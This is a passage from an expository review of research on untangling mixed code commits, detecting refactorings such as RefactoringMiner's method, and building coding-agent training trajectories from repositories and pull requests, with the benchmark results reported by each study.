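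To provide data for building the tool, two developers sorted their own changes into tasks over four months. Dias and colleagues then gave the tool to seven developers for two weeks of ordinary work. The median success rate was 91% and the mean was 75%, so the tool did well on a typical commit and badly on some others. The developers corrected the tool's suggested grouping instead of sorting the changes from scratch, which may have made them more inclined to accept it.

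Grouping edits by time can also fail, as *ChangeBeadsThreader* (Yamashita, Hayashi and Saeki, 2020) shows with an example of eight small edits. A developer adds two lines that print a value for debugging, then corrects two method calls soon after adding the second line. The clustering groups the second printing line with the corrections because they are close in time, and leaves the first printing line in a group by itself. Yamashita and colleagues think perfect automatic untangling is difficult because the idea of a "task" is ambiguous, so their tool lets the developer repair the groups by hand.

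Language models have improved considerably on older methods. Hou and colleagues use one model instance to look for dependencies in the code, a second to look for shared purposes, and a third to reconcile their answers. The system assigned 72% of changed statements to the right group in C# and 69% in Java, compared with 50% and 38% for the best earlier method. A single prompt to the same model reached 60% and 59%, so much of the improvement came from simply using a language model. Memorised code is unlikely to explain the results, because the system did almost as well on commits made after the model's release.

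In these tests, researchers merge several commits that supposedly have one purpose each and check whether a method recovers the originals. Zhu and colleagues' system infers a purpose for each change before grouping the changes. They also tested it on a small set of real commits annotated by expert developers. Judged against those annotations, it placed 61.6% of changed statements in the correct group in C# and 64.7% in Java, so it misplaced more than a third in both languages.

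Koh and colleagues set an easier task, in which the model decides whether a commit includes each of seven types of purpose, without assigning lines to them. Their best model, which they trained for the task, got 10% of these decisions wrong with the commit message and 15% without it. The messages may help less in practice, because Koh and colleagues made each tangled commit by joining single-purpose commits and their messages. Every purpose therefore had a description, whereas a developer who commits three things at once may mention only one.

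### Lines whose purpose people dispute

Some of the software's errors may be faults in the answer key. In 17 of the 50 mistakes that Hou and colleagues inspected, a supposedly single-purpose commit contained unrelated changes, and the system was marked wrong for separating them. In another case, the system matched the answer key exactly by separating a bug fix from its tests, but a developer who reviewed the result objected that the fix and its tests were one task. Hou and colleagues conclude that the boundary of a concern is "inherently subjective and context-dependent".

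The data from Herbold and colleagues show how often such disputes arise. Careless clicks explain some of the disagreement. From lines on which three people agreed and one did not, the researchers estimated that a labeller makes a random mistake on about 9% of lines in production code. If mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly two of four labellers slip on the same line is

$$\binom{4}{2} \times 0.09^2 \times 0.91^2 \approx 0.04$$

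Random mistakes would therefore leave about 4% of production lines without agreement, but the actual figure was at least 14.3%. (According to the abstract, about 11% of lines led to active disagreement.) Most of the disputes were about whether a line was part of the bug fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement, and an explanation of the line would have to get these distinctions right.

One common dispute concerns a line that crashes when a value is missing. The developer puts the line inside a new block that runs only if the value exists, which indents the line but doesn't otherwise change it. Labellers disagreed about whether the indented line was part of the fix or only a change of layout. If the developer had written the check differently, the line would not have appeared in the diff. The labellers understood what the developer was doing and why, but they had no obvious rule for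 deciding which lines belonged to the fix.

People can still often tell what a line is for. Overall agreement was substantial by the usual statistical standard, and people had little trouble recognising tests and documentation. But the labels are much coarser than the reasoning that a language model writes. Four people can agree that a line repairs the bug while each imagines different reasoning behind it, and for the disputed lines they don't even agree on the category. The four may not include the person who wrote the code. When a model generates a rationale for a disputed line, there is no firm ground truth for checking it, and a second model or a panel of experts would only add more opinions.

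Dias and colleagues argue that a commit's author, at the time of committing, is the person best able to sort the changes into tasks, so they collected their data from developers as they committed. Public repositories seldom contain comparable data.

### Whether tangling harms trained models

Most of the evidence concerns models that predict or locate bugs. Herbold and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2013), who found that tangled fixes in the training data made such models less accurate, and three other studies in which tangling distorted the measured performance. Yamashita and colleagues cite Herzig and Zeller, who found that tangling linked at least 16.5% of source files to unrelated bug reports. *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets* (2025) proposes cleaning the data with language models that judge from the diff and the commit message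 whether a change inside a method belongs to the bug fix.

These models learn to label code, so the results don't directly apply to a model that learns from written reasoning. The likely harm to such a model is that it learns to produce connections like the one between the spelling correction and the empty list. This might not show in its scores, just as mismatched traces barely lowered scores in the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues.

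Jiang and colleagues tested whether untangled history helps a model that is already trained. They took 453 patches in which coding agents had broken something, split each into a sequence of smaller commits, and asked other models to repair the patch. The share of successful repairs rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Of four more models tested on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The models also received the result of an automatic search for the commit that had caused the failure, so the gain doesn't come from the untangling alone. Two other untangling methods, without that search, gave smaller gains.

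Their method also requires that the code still runs after every commit in the sequence. If one change renames an entry in a table and another updates the code that looks it up, both must be in the same commit, or the program fails in between. In a separate test, the method met this requirement on all 131 patches, whereas between a fifth and over a third of the histories from rival methods had at least one broken version. The requirement makes the history useful for finding bugs, but developers' code is often broken between one edit and the next, so a sequence in which every version runs doesn't show how most of them worked.

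## Inferring refactorings from before-and-after code

Developers mix different kinds of changes together in a commit, and refactorings are probably the easiest kind for software to recognise. A refactoring restructures code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable, moving a class to another file, or turning part of a long method into a separate method. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have written programs that compare two versions of a project and list the refactorings between them. This is the best-studied case of inferring developers' actions from snapshots, so it gives a fair idea of what such inference can achieve under good conditions.

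### How RefactoringMiner compares two versions

One of the most accurate detectors is RefactoringMiner, from Concordia University in Canada. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), in *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool*, explain how it works. An invented example in Java makes the steps easier to follow. The old version has one method, which adds up the prices in an order and prints the sum:

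```java
void printBill(Order order) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (Item item : order.items())
        sum += item.price();
    print("Due: " + sum);
}
```

The new version has two:

```java
void printBill(Order order) {
    int sum = addPrices(order);
    print("Due: " + sum);
}

int addPrices(Order order) {
    int total = 0;
    for (Item item : order.items())
        total += item.price();
    return total;
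}
```

RefactoringMiner first pairs classes, methods and fields (a class's stored values) whose signatures are the same in both versions. In Java, a method's signature is its name and the types of its inputs. RefactoringMiner therefore pairs the two versions of `printBill` and leaves `addPrices` unmatched for now.

RefactoringMiner then pairs the statements inside each pair of methods. It tries replacing parts of one statement with parts of the other, such as one variable name with another, and accepts the pair only if the two texts become identical. Many older tools instead accept two statements as a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. RefactoringMiner also checks that the replacements are consistent across the class.

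The `print` statement matches its unchanged copy. The loop has no match in the new `printBill`, but `printBill` now calls a new method, `addPrices`, so RefactoringMiner compares the leftover statements with the body of `addPrices`. They match once `total` replaces `sum`. The line `int sum = 0` could also match the line that calls `addPrices`, and RefactoringMiner resolves such ties by discarding the match that contains the call.

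A second set of rules turns these matches into named operations. The basic condition is that a pair of methods has more matched statements than unmatched ones. In `addPrices`, three statements are matched and only `return total` is not. If code was moved from an existing method to a new one and replaced by a call, the change is an Extract Method refactoring. If `total` consistently replaces `sum`, that suggests the variable was renamed.

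RefactoringMiner then makes three more comparisons among the classes and methods that have no match with the same signature. First, it compares the statements of unmatched methods within a class, which reveals renamed methods and changed inputs. Next, it pairs unmatched classes by the methods and fields they share, which reveals classes that developers renamed, moved, split or merged. Finally, it compares the remaining methods across all classes to find those that moved from one class to another.

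Some of these choices are close. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis found identical repeated statements, such as two copies of the same `return`, in 752 of the 988 commits they used for testing. Version 3.0 chooses between candidates based on how similar the statements and their neighbours are, how deeply the statements are nested, and their positions in the surrounding block.

Different tools can describe the same change in different ways. In a commit to Facebook's build tool Buck, a developer moved almost the whole body of the method `getAllPaths` into a new method, `getAllPathsWork`, and made the old method call the new one. GumTree, a general tool for comparing syntax trees, searches for a short list of edits that turns one version into the other. It pairs the old method with the new one, which makes the change look like a rename. RefactoringMiner pairs the two versions of `getAllPaths` and reports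 an extraction. Both lists of edits produce the committed code. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis prefer RefactoringMiner's longer list because it explains the call and fits a common reason for extracting a method, offering the same functionality for a different type of input. This is convincing, but it relies on knowing what programmers usually do as well as on the two snapshots.

### What the accuracy scores measure

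Researchers score detectors by precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct reports}}{\text{all reports}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct reports}}{\text{all refactorings in the benchmark}}$$

A cautious detector that reports only obvious cases can have high precision and low recall. *RefFilter* (2025), which uses RefactoringMiner 2.0 to find conflicts between developers' changes, gives the tool's average precision as 99.6% and its recall as 94% over 40 kinds of refactoring. The benchmark contains 7,226 refactorings from 536 commits to 185 Java projects, so the tool missed about 430 of them. According to *RefModel* (2025), two of the researchers behind the benchmark confirmed its entries by hand. Refactorings absent from the benchmark can't count as missed, so the true recall is lower if the tool misses a larger share of those than of the ones listed.

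The scores apply only to the 40 kinds of refactoring that RefactoringMiner 2.0 could detect. The project now lists 106 kinds of change, from moving a class to adding a single keyword to a variable. *An Automated Approach to Discovering Software Refactorings by Comparing Successive Versions*, which introduces the rival detector ReExtractor+, argues that existing tools need substantially better precision.

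Java also suits this method better than some other languages. *ActRef* (2025), which presents a Python detector, argues that matching whole statements works well when the code's structure is stable and variable types help to identify them. Python programmers often rewrite part of a long expression within a statement, and matching then fails or produces a wrong label. Results from Java may therefore be too optimistic for Python projects such as Waitress.

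Even a perfect score would not show what the developer did, because the people who check a report compare the two versions and decide whether the label fits the difference. In the billing example, the developer might have selected the loop and used the editor's Extract Method command. Another developer might have typed `addPrices` first, tested it, and only then deleted the loop. A third might have written `addPrices` for a different purpose and noticed later that `printBill` could use it. "Extract Method" correctly describes the change in all three cases, but only the first developer made the change in a single action.

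Developers' definitions of a named refactoring don't always match the detectors' definitions, either. *RefModel* cites a survey in which 53 developers from popular Java projects considered six scenarios. In four of them, most respondents preferred the way the Eclipse editor carries out the refactoring to the detectors' definition.

### Refactoring mixed with other work

A refactoring is easiest to detect when nothing else has happened to the same code. In the 2012 CodingTracker study, Negara and colleagues found that 46% of refactored program elements and 58% of refactored methods also changed in some other way before the commit, through either a second refactoring or an ordinary edit. The share is higher for methods because it includes any edit inside the method's body, while the 46% figure includes only changes to the element, its contents and the statement around it.

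Those percentages come from only ten developers and leave out refactorings done by hand. To include these, Negara, Chen and colleagues wrote an algorithm that detects ten common kinds of refactoring in CodingTracker's logs (*A Comparative Study of Manual and Automated Refactorings*, 2013). It found 5,371 refactorings by 23 developers, 2,820 done by hand and 2,551 with Eclipse's commands. The 2012 overlap figures therefore cover less than half of the refactorings developers do, and the percentages for manual ones could be higher or lower.

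Studies of when people refactor also suggest that they rarely do it as a separate task. Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009), in *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, tested common beliefs about refactoring against four data sets covering more than 13,000 developers and 240,000 refactorings made with tools. This line of research distinguishes floss refactoring, which developers do in between other coding, from root-canal refactoring, which they do in sessions set aside for restructuring. Murphy-Hill (2016), in *How Are Developers Using Refactoring Tools*, reports that 91% of refactorings took place during floss refactoring.

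The logs of the 23 developers show somewhat more concentrated work. Negara and colleagues looked for clusters of at least three refactorings with few other edits among them. They found that 45% of refactorings belonged to a cluster when they required at least as many refactoring edits as other edits, and 28% when they required ten times as many. The two studies measure different things, but in both, most refactorings took place among other edits.

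RefactoringMiner reports the refactorings in a commit as an unordered set, so anyone who wants to turn them into a sequence of steps has to choose the order. Five independent refactorings could have happened in 5! = 120 orders, even before counting the ways to interleave them with a bug fix. Putting all five first, as preparation, would describe a "root-canal" session, one devoted to refactoring, which is less common than mixing refactoring with other changes.

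### Refactorings that never reach a commit

The finding that about 30% of refactorings never reach version control also comes originally from the 2013 study. Negara and colleagues counted a refactoring as lost only if later edits overwrote all of it before the developer committed the file. Refactorings that partly survived counted as reaching the commit, so the commit can still be a poor record of many in the remaining 70%.

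The loss depends heavily on the kind of refactoring. Of the field renames, 64% were lost, but none of the refactorings that replaced a variable with its value were. Refactorings made by hand were lost 40% of the time, compared with 16% for those made with Eclipse's commands. The researchers had not expected this gap and left explaining it to later work.

The pattern varied with experience. Among developers with less than five years of programming experience, 38% of automated refactorings and 10% of manual ones were lost. Among those with more than ten years, the figures were 2% and 39%. Negara and colleagues suggest that novices try the automatic commands to see what they do and then undo them. If so, the missing refactorings include experiments from which a model could learn something about how beginners explore a tool. But there were only five novices and six developers in the most experienced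 group, so one person's habits could account for much of the difference.

The 30% figure covers only ten kinds of refactoring and shares the limits of the rest of the CodingTracker data, including its age. For people who had used the tool for 50 hours or less, the figure was only 12%, perhaps because they had made few commits by then.

Lost renames can also make a detector's report misleading even when it is correct. If a developer renames a field from `n` to `count` and then to `itemCount` before committing, the detector reports a single rename from `n` to `itemCount`, although the developer made the change in two steps.

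### Refactorings spread over several commits

A commit can also contain only part of a refactoring. The project mbassador, a Java library for passing messages between parts of a program, had a file called Mbassador.java that contained several classes. In one commit, a developer copied the class `FilteredAsynchronousSubscription` into a new file. In the next, the developer deleted the original. The first commit only adds code and the second only removes it, so neither shows a move. When RefactoringMiner compares the code before the first commit with the code after the second, it reports a Move Class refactoring.

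Chen and Hayashi (2022), in *Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*, combined neighbouring commits from 19 Java projects and ran RefactoringMiner on both the original and the combined commits. On average, 2.0% of pairs contained a type of refactoring that neither commit showed by itself. The share rose to 4.3% for groups of three and 6.9% for groups of four.

That method compared only refactoring types, so it missed a newly visible Move Class if one of the original commits contained a different Move Class. Chen and Hayashi (2026) fixed this in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* by tracing each refactoring back to the line of code where it started. They also extended the study to 32 projects and groups of up to five commits. For every 100 refactorings in the original commits, an average of 5.71 more appeared only after squashing,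 and 9.89 of the original ones disappeared.

The refactorings found only in groups of commits were often large. For every 100 class merges that RefactoringMiner found in single commits, it found another 86 only in groups. For package splits (a package is a named group of classes), the number was 81. Studying commits one at a time therefore misses many of the biggest design changes, because developers tend to make them in stages.

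Chen and Hayashi read 50 of the refactorings that disappeared. In 38 cases, another change had removed something the detector needed. In the project retrolambda, for example, one commit introduced a class called `BytecodeFileVisitor` and the next renamed it `ClasspathVisitor`. After squashing, `ClasspathVisitor` appears as a new class, with no sign of the rename. In nine cases, a larger refactoring had absorbed a smaller one, and in three, a developer had reversed the refactoring soon afterwards.

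A squash-merge also combines commits, so it probably hides some refactorings in a real project's main history and makes others visible. The rates may differ from Chen and Hayashi's because they combined neighbouring commits mechanically, whereas a squash-merge combines the commits of one pull request, which are more likely to belong together.

Combined commits contain more changes, which could make the detector less accurate. One researcher reviewed all 55 refactorings that RefactoringMiner 3.0.4 found in mbassador only after commits were squashed, and judged 53 of them correct. That is a precision of 96%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 88% and 99%. The check also covers only one project and doesn't measure recall.

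One of the two errors was a plausible but wrong match between methods. A test class contained the methods `testRemove1` and `testRemove2`. Over four commits, the developer deleted `testRemove2`, renamed `testRemove1` to `testRemove2`, and added a new method called `testCompleteRemoval`. RefactoringMiner reported that `testRemove1` had become `testCompleteRemoval` because the two had some similar code.

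Analyzing commits separately and analyzing them together sometimes give different answers that are both correct. In Netflix's zuul project, a developer replaced an input called `uri` with one called `path`, then added another called `scheme` four commits later. The separate commits show a renamed input and then a new one, while the combined change shows one input split into two. The combined description is neater, but it would be a poor guide to the developer's thinking if they realized they needed `scheme` only after the first change.

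### Whether the developer intended a refactoring

Chen and Hayashi examined 110 of the refactorings that appeared only after squashing. In 84 of them, none of the separate changes was itself a refactoring, as with the copy and the deletion in mbassador. The other 26 were combinations of smaller refactorings. Chen and Hayashi think developers often divide a difficult change into steps to reduce the risk to users, but they say some developers may not realise that their edits add up to a refactoring.

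The mbassador commits are compatible with either explanation. The developer may have planned the move from the start, or may have created the new files for another reason and tidied up later. In the message for the commit that copied the class, the developer wrote that it "introduced specialized subscriptions for better performance and customization options", which sounds like new functionality. In the message for the commit that deleted the original, the developer mentioned refactoring and repackaging. Chen and Hayashi infer a plan to give each class its own file, but note that they did not consult the developers.

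Code can still provide some evidence of purpose. If a new method replaces two copies of the same code, the change at least removes duplication. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite a study by Aalizadeh of 346,000 Extract Method refactorings, which attributed 41% to reusing the extracted code within the same commit and 25% to eliminating existing duplicates. A language model could make similar inferences and would often be right about the benefit of a change. It is harder to infer whether the developer had that benefit in mind before starting or discovered it along the way.

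Commit messages only occasionally indicate whether the developer intended the overall change. In Chen and Hayashi's sample, the messages for 22 of the 110 groups suggested that a refactoring extended over several commits. An unusually clear one, from zuul, described a refactoring as "Still not complete". For the other 88 groups, a detector can accurately name the overall change, but the commits and their messages don't establish whether the developer set out to make it. They also contain nothing about alternatives that the developer tried and dropped between commits.

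## How training trajectories are built from repositories

Commits and their messages leave out much of the work, so turning a repository into a trajectory means supplying the missing steps. Zeng and colleagues have a language model write an account of how someone could have built a finished project. *daVinci-Dev* uses pull requests, which preserve more of the real sequence and so require less invention. Other researchers use repositories only to set tasks, and record AI agents attempting them.

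### Rebuilding a project file by file

Zeng and colleagues illustrate their format with a small Python project in which `operations.py` defines a function that adds two numbers and `main.py` calls it. The trajectory begins with a request for a calculator. A "main agent" reasons that it has to create `operations.py` first because `main.py` depends on it, and it delegates each file to a "sub-agent". The sub-agent for `main.py` reads `operations.py`, plans to import its function, and writes the file. The main agent then notes that the project is complete.

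A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes the whole session as text, including the commands and the replies to them, without an agent carrying any of it out. The model first receives all the project's code and the folder structure, and writes a task brief and an order in which to create the files. The brief must not mention implementation details. Then, for each file, the model receives the finished code and the code of related files, and writes the thoughts of a programmer who has not yet seen the finished file. These thoughts must include the actual names of classes, variables or functions in that file, so the imagined programmer may plan to use a name that the model copied from the finished code.

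To keep the session close to the real project, Zeng and colleagues also give the model a graph of which files import which, and an outline of the classes and functions in each file. The pipeline then inserts the real file contents, but the model generates all the thoughts. The order of the files is partly based on the real imports. These suggest that `operations.py` should come before `main.py`, but in a larger project they usually allow many orders.

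The imagined sub-agents can only read a file, write a file, and report that they have finished, so they can't run anything. They write each file once, in its final form. The trajectories therefore contain no failed tests or reverted edits, although Zeng and colleagues list debugging among the steps they want to restore. If they applied the method to Waitress after the bug fix, the trajectory would include only the corrected version of task.py, not the bug or the fix.

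Zeng and colleagues tested only whether their trajectories are useful for training. They did not compare the trajectories with recordings of people building software.

### Rewriting thoughts to make the code easier to predict

The first version of a thought may be vague, so Zeng and colleagues search for better ones. They judge a thought by how much it helps a language model predict the real code that follows, which they measure by perplexity. Perplexity is calculated from the same penalty as in training, −log *p* for each token. For code *x* with *n* tokens, after thoughts *z*, it is

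$$\text{PPL}(x \mid z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely options each time. If a new thought contains the third token and raises its probability to 1, the perplexity falls to 2.

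The search divides the reasoning into steps. For each step, a language model writes two alternatives, and the program measures the perplexity of the real file with each alternative in place. If the better alternative gives a lower perplexity than the original step, it replaces that step. The program goes through the reasoning three times. The model that writes the alternatives is given the finished code, but must write as if solving the problem for the first time, without mentioning a reference solution.

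In one example, a web page displays the results of a database query. The imagined programmer originally plans to store the results temporarily and display them "in the required format". After one round of rewriting, the plan specifies keeping the results for five minutes. After two rounds, it also includes the page's exact title and the exact pattern for each line of output, `{row[0]} has a :{row[1]}:`. A model that has just read this pattern can easily predict it in the code. The search can therefore lower perplexity by copying details from the finished file into the thoughts, whether or not anyone reasoned that way.

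The thoughts also become longer. The sub-agents' thoughts grew from about 900 tokens to 2,300, and the average project of 4,866 tokens of code became a trajectory of 12,083 tokens. In a separate check of 100 trajectories over ten rounds, the thoughts kept growing as perplexity fell.

Before training, Zeng and colleagues insert each sub-agent's session at the point where the main agent called it, producing one continuous text. They also mask the observations, so the model reads them but isn't penalized for predicting them badly. In the calculator example, the model learns to predict the decision to read `operations.py`, but not the contents that come back. It does learn to predict the text of `main.py`, because writing a file is an action.

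### Results compared with raw code

Zeng and colleagues collected about 300,000 repositories and generated 4 billion tokens of trajectories. They then trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, on a further 20 billion tokens. General text made up 70% of the mixture and a fixed set of repositories another 18%. The remaining 12% was raw code from the 300,000 repositories, trajectories without the search, or trajectories improved by the search, depending on the run. The rest of the mixture was the same in every run, which makes this a much better comparison than one between unrelated models.

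| Test (score in %) | Raw code | Trajectories | Trajectories with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: writing short functions | 34.76 | 36.59 | 37.20 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.16 | 34.51 | 36.46 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.37 | 31.05 | 30.26 |
| Ruler: using information in long texts, 64,000 tokens | 61.00 | 58.10 | 61.80 |
| APTBench: skills needed by agents, overall | 29.02 | 30.10 | 29.65 |
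| APTBench: planning a bug fix | 37.04 | 40.74 | 38.68 |
| APTBench: choosing the right fix | 26.72 | 28.02 | 25.43 |
| APTBench: open-ended planning for research | 16.11 | 13.42 | 10.40 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 34.76% to 37.20% means 61 problems solved instead of 57. A second training run could easily differ by that much by chance. Raw code had a much larger effect. A model trained with the earlier recipe that Zeng and colleagues built on, without the new repositories, solved only 27.

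On APTBench, which turns parts of an agent's work into questions for models that have had no agent training, the trajectories raised the overall score by about one point, and by less with the search. The search also hurt open-ended planning, where the score was more than a third below the raw-code model's. This may be because the search favours thoughts that lead to one particular file, whereas an open-ended task has no single correct answer, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation. They write that both kinds of trajectory beat raw code at every length on Ruler, but in their own figures the trajectories without search are 2.9 points behind raw code at 64,000 tokens.

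The experiment held the number of tokens constant, but not the amount of distinct code. The 12% share comes to 2.4 billion tokens. If the reported averages apply to the whole collection, the raw code would total only about 1.5 billion, so the model trained on it must have repeated some of it. The searched trajectories are longer, so 2.4 billion tokens would cover only about 200,000 of the 300,000 projects. It isn't clear which model this difference favours.

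The trajectories also differ from the raw code by adding a task brief, a planned file order, repeated readings of related files, and thoughts. The experiment did not include a version with the same files in the same order but without the thoughts, so it does not show whether the thoughts themselves helped.

### Rebuilding pull requests

*daVinci-Dev* needs less invented material because a pull request already contains a problem, a solution and often several steps between them. Its 68.6 billion tokens of reconstructed work come from two collections of merged pull requests. The Python collection contains 6 million pull requests that each change one to five Python files, drawn from about 740,000 repositories. The general collection contains 4 million in many programming languages, from the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. The pipeline excludes pull requests created by bots and examples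 longer than 32,000 tokens.

The earlier Waitress example comes from the Python collection, whose layout follows the stages of an agent's work. The "Relevant Files Found" section represents finding and reading the code, and the model's summary represents reasoning. The pipeline lists only the files that the pull request changed, so it omits files that the developer read but didn't change. For Waitress, the omitted files might include the code that first splits a request into headers.

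During mid-training, *daVinci-Dev* trains the model to predict every token in the example, including the name of the right file immediately after the bug report, before any search. This may be useful, but it is closer to recalling where such bugs usually are than to investigating one.

The edits keep more of the real history. If a pull request has several commits, the pipeline presents them in time order, including any that a squash-merge would hide from the main branch's history.

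A language model, Qwen3-235B, writes the summary from the pull request's title, description, issue and diffs. It also rewrites the commit messages, since many contain only a word such as "fix" or "update". For each message, the model receives the commit's diff and the pull request summary, with instructions to make the message clearer and more educational. The new message comes before the edit in the example and reads like the developer's plan for it, although the model wrote it after seeing the edit.

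The general collection has a different format, which includes developers' comments and reviews. In the printed example, from a build tool called Parcel, a contributor proposes reading a port number from the computer's settings, one reviewer suggests a different form, and another approves the change. The commit message, "use env port", is still the contributor's own, and there is no model-written summary. These exchanges record only the reasoning that people chose to share at the time. *daVinci-Dev* keeps the developers' names in this collection and acknowledges that a model could memorise them.

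Pull requests in this form lack the results of running code, so *daVinci-Dev* adds the rollouts described earlier, from an agent using the model GLM-4.6. These rollouts total 3.1 billion tokens, including 2.4 billion from failed attempts, but the pipeline repeats the successful attempts three times during training.

### Which source of data helped

*daVinci-Dev* tested several combinations of its data on SWE-Bench Verified, with models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In most cases, it then fine-tuned the model on the successful rollouts.

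| Mid-training data | Fine-tuned on successful rollouts? | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | No | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Rollouts and Python pull requests | No | 49.9% | 54.8% |
| None | Yes | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | Yes | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| Python and general pull requests | Yes | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Rollouts and Python pull requests | Yes | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| Rollouts, Python and general pull requests | Yes | 56.1% | 58.5% |

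Adding Python pull requests to the rollouts raised the larger model's score by 7.7 points without fine-tuning. *daVinci-Dev* concludes that rollouts teach a model how to interact with its environment, while pull requests provide knowledge of code and a wide variety of changes. That is plausible, but the pull requests also increased training from 4.5 billion to 46.4 billion tokens.

After fine-tuning on successful rollouts, the Python pull requests alone made almost no difference, with scores of 56.5% and 56.6% for the larger model and 52.9% and 53.0% for the smaller one. Scores improved only when *daVinci-Dev* also used the general collection or added rollouts to mid-training. Judging by the printed examples, the Python collection has more reasoning written by a model and the general one has more written by people. These results don't show that the human comments caused the improvement, because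 the general collection also adds 26.7 billion tokens and many programming languages, and *daVinci-Dev* did not test it separately.

The reconstructed pull requests helped both models more when the later fine-tuning was light. In that setting, the smaller model went from 34.8% to 39.5%. This suggests that models can also learn much of what they learn from the pull requests from a larger set of good rollouts.

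The best result, 58.5%, came from a January 2026 recipe that started from older models. It is far below the current frontier scores on the same benchmark, which *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists as 96.2% for GPT-5.6-sol and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. *daVinci-Dev* is still informative because it compares different training data on the same starting models.

A newer recipe from NVIDIA uses pull requests without adding invented reasoning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) combined 12.1 million pull requests with whole repositories, commit histories and automatic build logs, all in their natural formats. Agent rollouts made up 10% of the mixture. In an early experiment with 100 billion tokens, they trained one model on the full mixture and another without the rollouts, then fine-tuned both in the same way. On SWE-Bench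 Verified, the full-mixture model scored 63.5%, the model without rollouts scored 60.5%, and a model that had skipped mid-training scored 59.7%. These are single training runs, so the 0.8-point difference between the last two may be due to chance.

The commit histories had a clearer effect on a different skill. Some of Singhal and colleagues' examples contain a file's original text, the real commits that changed it, in order, and its final text. Adding examples like these raised the share of exact answers from 1.3% to 29.8% on a test of whether a model can work out a file's final state from its history. Real sequences of changes can therefore teach a model to track changes to code, even though they don't include people's reasons for making them.

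Singhal and colleagues also tested whether a model should learn to predict its tools' replies. Including these replies in the training loss lowered the score on SWE-Bench Verified from 37.8% to 27.5%. This supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to mask the replies, and raises the question of whether *daVinci-Dev* would have done better if it had masked them in its mid-training rollouts.

### Using repositories only to create tasks

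Another approach hides a developer's solution to a problem and records an agent's attempt to solve it, rather than reconstructing the developer's work. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), which presents a small general-purpose agent model, describes a typical pipeline. The pipeline selects a real change, restores the project to the commit before it, and builds an environment in which the agent can run the code. The agent receives a task description but can't see the original change or the tests used for grading.

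The pipeline first checks that the tests are suitable. Some must fail on the old code and pass with the developer's change, which shows that they detect the intended behaviour. Others must pass both before and after, so they can show whether an agent has broken something else. Several agent programs, including Claude Code, OpenHands and SWE-agent, then attempt each task. They differ in their instructions, editing tools and strategies. Some explore the project widely, while others go directly to a likely location.

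*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* keeps only attempts that pass the tests. It also filters out incorrect commands, endless loops and redundant actions, while trying to preserve useful debugging. If a successful attempt still contains a bad step, that step and its consequences stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to imitate the step. The finished model scored 63.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, ahead of the larger Qwen3.5-9B at 53.1%. That score reflects the whole training process, including new pre-training and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure the value of these attempts alone.

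Rollouts don't always require running the project's code. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), agents produced 300,000 trajectories on 150,000 tasks by searching and editing without running any code. These trajectories contained 40% fewer tokens than those with execution. In a second stage, agents could run code and react to the results. The trajectories without execution include real searches, unlike *daVinci-Dev*'s reconstructed pull requests, but they also lack test results.

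Zeng and colleagues had a model imagine building whole projects, but agents can also actually build them. *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes RepoFactory, a system that gives an agent a written specification and an empty workspace, then grades the result with tests. The agent never sees the original code, but it can run its own code and revise it after an error. The median trajectory used for training has 64 turns. Training on 10,947 such trajectories raised one model's score on a benchmark of building complete projects from 23.8% to 46.4%.

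*DeNovoSWE* (2026) also trains models on agents' attempts to build complete projects from documents, using 4,818 tasks. One model's score rose from 5.8% to 47.2%, but a stronger model's score rose only from 43.8% to 50.0%, so the benefit depends heavily on the model's initial ability.

Failures are common when agents write complete programs themselves. *MindForge* (2026) examined 1,001 such trajectories, and 736 contained an observed failure. The trajectories that Zeng and colleagues generated contain no observed failures because their imagined agents never run the code. Rollouts therefore give models much better practice in responding to errors. But these are an AI agent's errors, and people may make different ones or respond differently.

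RepoFactory also lets an agent alter the original project's reference code, specification and tests to make a task larger or its parts more interdependent. It keeps a change only if the reference code still passes all the tests and the empty workspace passes none. These changes raised the trained model's score from 41.3% to 46.4% on the benchmark of complete projects, but they also move the task further from what human developers did.

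*daVinci-Agency* (2026) keeps more of a project's real development by linking up to five pull requests that refer to one another, such as a new feature and later repairs to it. An agent works through them in order, carrying its own changes forward. A language model compares each result with the developer's change and gives feedback for up to three revisions. People therefore set the sequence of goals, but the agent chooses the steps towards each one. The resulting trajectories average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. Fine-tuning the model GLM-4.6 on 239 of them produced a 47% relative improvement on a benchmark of long tasks with many tools.

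### Guiding an agent with the developer's change

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that an attempt is a good training example. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) examined the Qwen3-Coder-480B attempts that a standard pipeline would keep. In 7.6% of them, the agent reached its 100-step limit without finishing normally, but its code happened to pass. The agent never succeeded on 70.2% of the tasks, so those tasks contributed nothing to the training data.

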